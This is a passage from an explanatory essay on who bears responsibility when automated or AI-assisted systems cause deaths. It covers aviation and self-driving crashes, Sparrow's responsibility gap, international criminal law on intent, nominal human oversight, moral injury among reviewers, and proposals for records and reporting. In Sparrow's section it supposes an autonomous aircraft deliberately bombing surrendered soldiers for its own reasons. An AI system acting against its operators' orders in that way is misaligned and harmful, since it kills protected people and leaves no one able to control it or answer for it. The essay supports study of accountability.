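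A pilot recovers from a stall by pushing the nose down, and the crew had plenty of height to do so. But the wings soon met the air at such an extreme angle that the computer treated the reading as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid and the warning started again. The two pilots were also moving their control sticks in opposite directions, and neither could feel what the other was doing. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

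French investigators listed several causes, including training and how the aircraft's systems gave feedback, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft. The autopilot had met its certification standard by handing over control as designed. Elish argues that, by that standard, only the pilots could have malfunctioned.

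The pilots did make a fatal mistake, and an operator can be a crumple zone without being innocent. This makes the idea hard to test, since nobody can measure how much of the blame the pilots deserved. Elish gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the fault, and the public heard about it only after investigators had traced it to the manufacturer. Operators seem to be blamed most easily when they look as if they could have stepped in, as an officer who approves targets always does.

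In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Video showed the safety driver looking down, and the local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Federal investigators later found that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that automatic braking software was switched off. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

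### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Elish's operators get too much of the blame. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, worried that there might be nobody to blame at all. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, for reasons of its own. His argument has roughly five steps:

1. An army fights justly only if someone can fairly answer for the people it kills.
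2. It is unfair to hold people responsible for choices they could neither control nor predict.
3. The more autonomous a weapon is, the less its programmers and its commander control or predict its choices.
4. The weapon cannot answer for them either, because punishment requires something that can suffer.
5. Beyond some level of autonomy, therefore, nobody can fairly answer for the deaths, and using the weapon is wrong.

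Sparrow defends the first premise as a minimum of respect for the people killed. He argues that an army treats people like vermin if it kills them and no one answers for it, and that their relatives are owed a reason. He compares the weapon to a child soldier, who is too independent for his commander to fully control but too young to bear responsibility himself. Sparrow thinks an army that declared the commander responsible for the weapon's actions would risk punishing him for something he did not control.

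This argument is mainly about future weapons. Sparrow thought existing ones were still close enough to artillery, where an officer accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place. The same is probably true of a drone that searches a defined area of farmland for rocket launchers. But Sparrow also described a smaller version of the problem that arises even when a person makes the final decision. If a fighter pilot shoots at an aircraft because an AI display wrongly labelled it as hostile, is the pilot responsible? People who review machine-generated targets are in much the same position.

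### Commanders, states and designers

Sparrow's critics usually start with the commander. Filler's *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* uses the example of a US Navy captain who is asleep when her crew's negligence causes a collision with another ship. The Navy still relieves her of command, because she was responsible for building a crew that could sail safely without her. By the same reasoning, a commander who uses a weapon he cannot predict is at fault for using it, and any gap in accountability comes from institutional choices. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) similarly argues that militaries already apportion responsibility through command rather than direct control.

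This answers much of Sparrow's argument. The commander decides whether to take the risk, even if he may not control which truck the weapon hits. But the analogy is limited, because losing command of a ship is a much lighter penalty than a war-crimes conviction and should require less proof of personal fault.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for what autonomous machines do. A general who accepts this responsibility has a good reason to demand better tests. But if he has no say over which weapons the army buys or how it uses them, he only takes the blame for other people's decisions, as a more junior operator might.

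A state can be held responsible even when no individual is guilty. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) cites Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts", which would make states liable for the harm their autonomous weapons do. Victims might then get compensation without having to prove what a particular officer knew. But a rich state can pay easily, and the officers who set the pace of an air campaign would hardly notice the cost.

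Designers and testers could also have legal duties, but these are currently weak. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, notes that weapons manufacturers do not typically owe a duty of care to the forces that use their products or to the people those products may hit. It is also hard to single out one person when so many contribute to a system. A narrow duty would be easier to enforce than a general one. For example, a tester who knows that the software fails in snow could be legally required to tell the units that will use it in winter.

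Kevin Jon Heller objects that human soldiers leave the same accountability gap. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) summarizes his view that a soldier who kills civilians by mistake has not committed a war crime either, so autonomous weapons are a special concern only if they widen the gap. They may well widen it, because one bad setting can cause the same mistake across a thousand targets.

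### What a criminal court has to prove

The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge. A person must mean to cause a consequence, such as civilian deaths, or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Foreseeing a risk and accepting it is usually not enough. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) notes that the court reaffirmed this strict reading in the Katanga case. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as sufficient for the crime of attacking civilians. Ordinary carelessness is generally not a war crime under either standard.

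Coco gives the example of a general who sends an autonomous weapon into a city, knowing it has mistaken civilians for fighters before, and it destroys a school. A court could convict him for taking that risk under the Yugoslav tribunal's standard, but under the Rome Statute prosecutors would probably have to show that he was virtually certain of the result.

Someone who approves a strike in a hurry is even harder to convict. Suppose he spends 20 seconds reviewing a house that software has identified as a militant's home, and he honestly believes the identification is correct. If it is wrong, he neither intended to attack civilians nor knew that he was doing so, and the case against him is weaker the more he trusted the software. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, warns that automation bias could exonerate an operator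 in this way.

If an operator approves 100 targets, each with a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all are right is 0.9^100, or about 0.003 percent, assuming the errors are independent. He can be practically certain that he has approved at least one wrong target. A prosecutor might call that knowledge, but the defence would reply that he didn't know which target was wrong, and that the charge concerns a particular attack. The prosecutor would have a stronger case against the commander who knew the error rate and decided to accept it.

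Military commanders face a broader rule, which covers crimes they "should have known" their subordinates were committing. But the rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. If the approver lacked the required intent, there may have been no crime for his commander to prevent, so the commander may not be responsible either.

Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, want courts to treat the software itself as a "digital subordinate". Commanders, developers and procurement officers could then be liable for failing to control it. But Oimann observes in *Why Command Responsibility May (not) Be a Solution to Address Responsibility Gaps* that the doctrine of command responsibility developed around people. Part of a commander's duty is to punish subordinates, and a commander cannot punish software. A procurement officer who bought the system three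 years before an unlawful strike would also have had no power to stop it. Scharf and Bazzy's other proposal seems fairer because it would apply to people who knowingly rely on AI in ways that make unlawful results more likely.

The approver's tap may also not be a decision in the moral sense, which involves weighing reasons and being able to choose otherwise. He had few reasons to weigh and was under strong pressure to say yes. But if he has known for weeks that he is approving targets without looking at them, he is still at fault for continuing, and so is whoever set the pace.

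### Seeming to be in the loop

*Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) distinguishes whether a person has real influence over a case from whether a person appears to have it. Official assurances tend to merge these two questions. Their answers give four combinations, shown here with examples from weapons.

| | A person has real influence | Nobody has real influence |
|---|---|---|
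| **A person appears to be involved** | "Manifest humanity": the F-15E officer who steered a weapon away from a church | "Skeuomorphic humanity": an officer who approves every target unread |
| **Nobody appears to be involved** | "Faux automation": a ground robot that looks self-directed but has a remote driver | "Full automation": the drone without an antenna that hit Zaporizhzhia |

A skeuomorph is a design that keeps the look of something it has replaced, such as a plastic table with a printed wood grain. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues were thinking mainly of civilian systems, including chatbots that seem human, and an officer who could still reject a target is a borderline case. But they count someone as in the loop only if that person has meaningful discretion over particular cases, and they cite European data-protection guidance that requires a reviewer to have the "authority and competence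 to change the decision". Crootof and colleagues would consider even an officer who never looks to be in the loop.

False appearances of human control also make it harder for the public to decide how much automation to accept. Legislators who hear that humans make every final decision may see nothing to debate.

Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues that agency, the capacity to make choices and act, is distributed between humans and machines and changes with how they work together. She therefore objects to treating control as belonging to either one or the other. For a target list, engineers choose the training data, an officer sets the priorities, the software combines the sources, and a reviewer accepts the result. Time pressure and too much data can shift agency towards the machine without anyone ordering it. *The End of Human Judgment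 in the Kill Chain?* (2026) describes a similar shift with agentic AI, which displaces people from important earlier steps such as combining data.

Bode's account describes staff work better than the image of one person in a loop, but it could also give everyone an excuse, because each contributor can point to the others. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) sets out four gaps in responsibility identified by the philosophers Santoni de Sio and Mecacci. There may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain the decision morally, nobody who can explain it to the public, or nobody in a position to prevent the harm. An army that keeps a person mainly to carry responsibility fills only the first gap, because that person can't give the reasons for a choice he barely made and wasn't able to prevent the strike.

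### Moral injury

People in this position may blame themselves too. Moral injury is lasting harm to a person's conscience from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. It differs from post-traumatic stress disorder, which centres on fear. Moral injury can lead to shame, withdrawal, substance abuse and suicide.

Paul Scharre once suggested that fewer soldiers would presumably suffer moral injury if autonomous weapons did the killing. Alexander (2025), a US Navy officer, disagrees in *Conscientious Centaurs*. He argues that members of human-machine teams can become "morally enmeshed" with the machine and feel that its acts are their own. He compares them to a Marine who cannot steer a bullet after firing it but still feels responsible for where it lands, and to a company commander who feels responsible for what his Marines do out of his sight.

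He also draws on moral luck, the idea that chance affects how people judge an act and how they feel about it. Suppose two officers launch the same kind of weapon with the same careful limits, and only one of the weapons hits a bus. The officer who launched it may think about the passengers for the rest of his life, even though he was as careful as the other officer.

Alexander's argument is theoretical, and he says there is little research on the people who will use such weapons. The closest evidence comes from crews of remotely piloted drones. Filler reports that long hours of high-definition surveillance often bring crews closer to the people they watch and expose the crews to moral injury. This evidence may not apply to a reviewer who sees a name for 20 seconds. He could feel little at the time and much more when he learns who was in the house.

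The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay defined moral injury as a betrayal of what is right by someone with legitimate authority. By that definition, an army could injure its own reviewers if it assured them that they were in control, gave them no time to use that control, and then blamed them for the result.

### Who has faced consequences

Governments have disciplined people after some earlier mistakes in which crews or planners relied on faulty data, databases or sensors.

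| Incident | Consequences |
|---|---|
| USS *Vincennes* shoots down an Iranian airliner, 1988 | The US Navy disciplined nobody. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to victims' families |
| US fighters shoot down two Black Hawks over Iraq, 1994 | One officer on the radar plane went before a court-martial, which acquitted him. The Air Force dropped charges against one of the pilots |
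| US bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers |
| Iranian air defences shoot down a Ukrainian airliner, 2020 | A court imprisoned the missile unit's commander for at least ten years and gave nine others shorter terms |
| US drone kills ten civilians in Kabul, 2021 | The Pentagon punished nobody |

These five cases are not a representative sample, and none involved software like Maven. But they show that the same kind of error can lead to anything from no punishment to a long prison term, depending on the government. The Iranian case looks most like a crumple zone. Iran blamed a misaligned radar and a crew that fired without permission, while victims' families complained that the trial had spared senior officials. Their complaint was reasonable, since Iran had left its airspace open to airliners on a night when it expected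 an American attack.

The American cases suggest the opposite danger, that an investigation finds so many small errors that nobody is held responsible for the result. Before the Belgrade bombing, an intelligence officer doubted the target and telephoned his concerns, but he had no power to stop the strike. The Pentagon has not published its findings on the Minab school strike, so the public does not know whether it has disciplined anyone.

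### Matching responsibility to power

One proposal is to name an approver for each target and give that person real authority to refuse. The European guidance that Brennan-Marquez and colleagues cite is a good minimum, but a military version would also need to ensure that a refusal stands. If a commander wants a thousand approvals in a shift and gives his staff a minute for each, the record should name him as the person who accepted the resulting rate of error.

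Good records would make such rules enforceable. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* recommends logging both the decision and what the operator could see when he approved it. For a target, the log could include the picture on his screen, its date, any warnings, and how long he had the file open. The Senate committee's draft would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, but investigators also need to know what the system showed the operator.

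Filler warns that being able to trace a decision through a log does not make anyone accountable for it. A detailed log of one reviewer's taps could even make him more convenient to blame. The army should therefore also record who set the quota, who decided how many reviewers to employ, and who accepted the software's error rate. Outsiders need access to these records too. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* discusses whether existing oversight bodies have a mandate to inspect the records of who authorized an AI system's use, and what extending that mandate would require.

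*Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, from the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, calls for incident reporting and verification between states, and for systems that people can audit and interrupt. Within an army, reports of near misses are probably the most useful, because they can reveal a bad file before anyone acts on it. But a reviewer who approves a school as a target and catches the mistake a minute later will hesitate to report it if he expects punishment. Aviation authorities deal with this by protecting pilots who promptly report honest mistakes, though not crimes. An army could do the same for its reviewers, and penalize only people who hide errors or ignore the reports.
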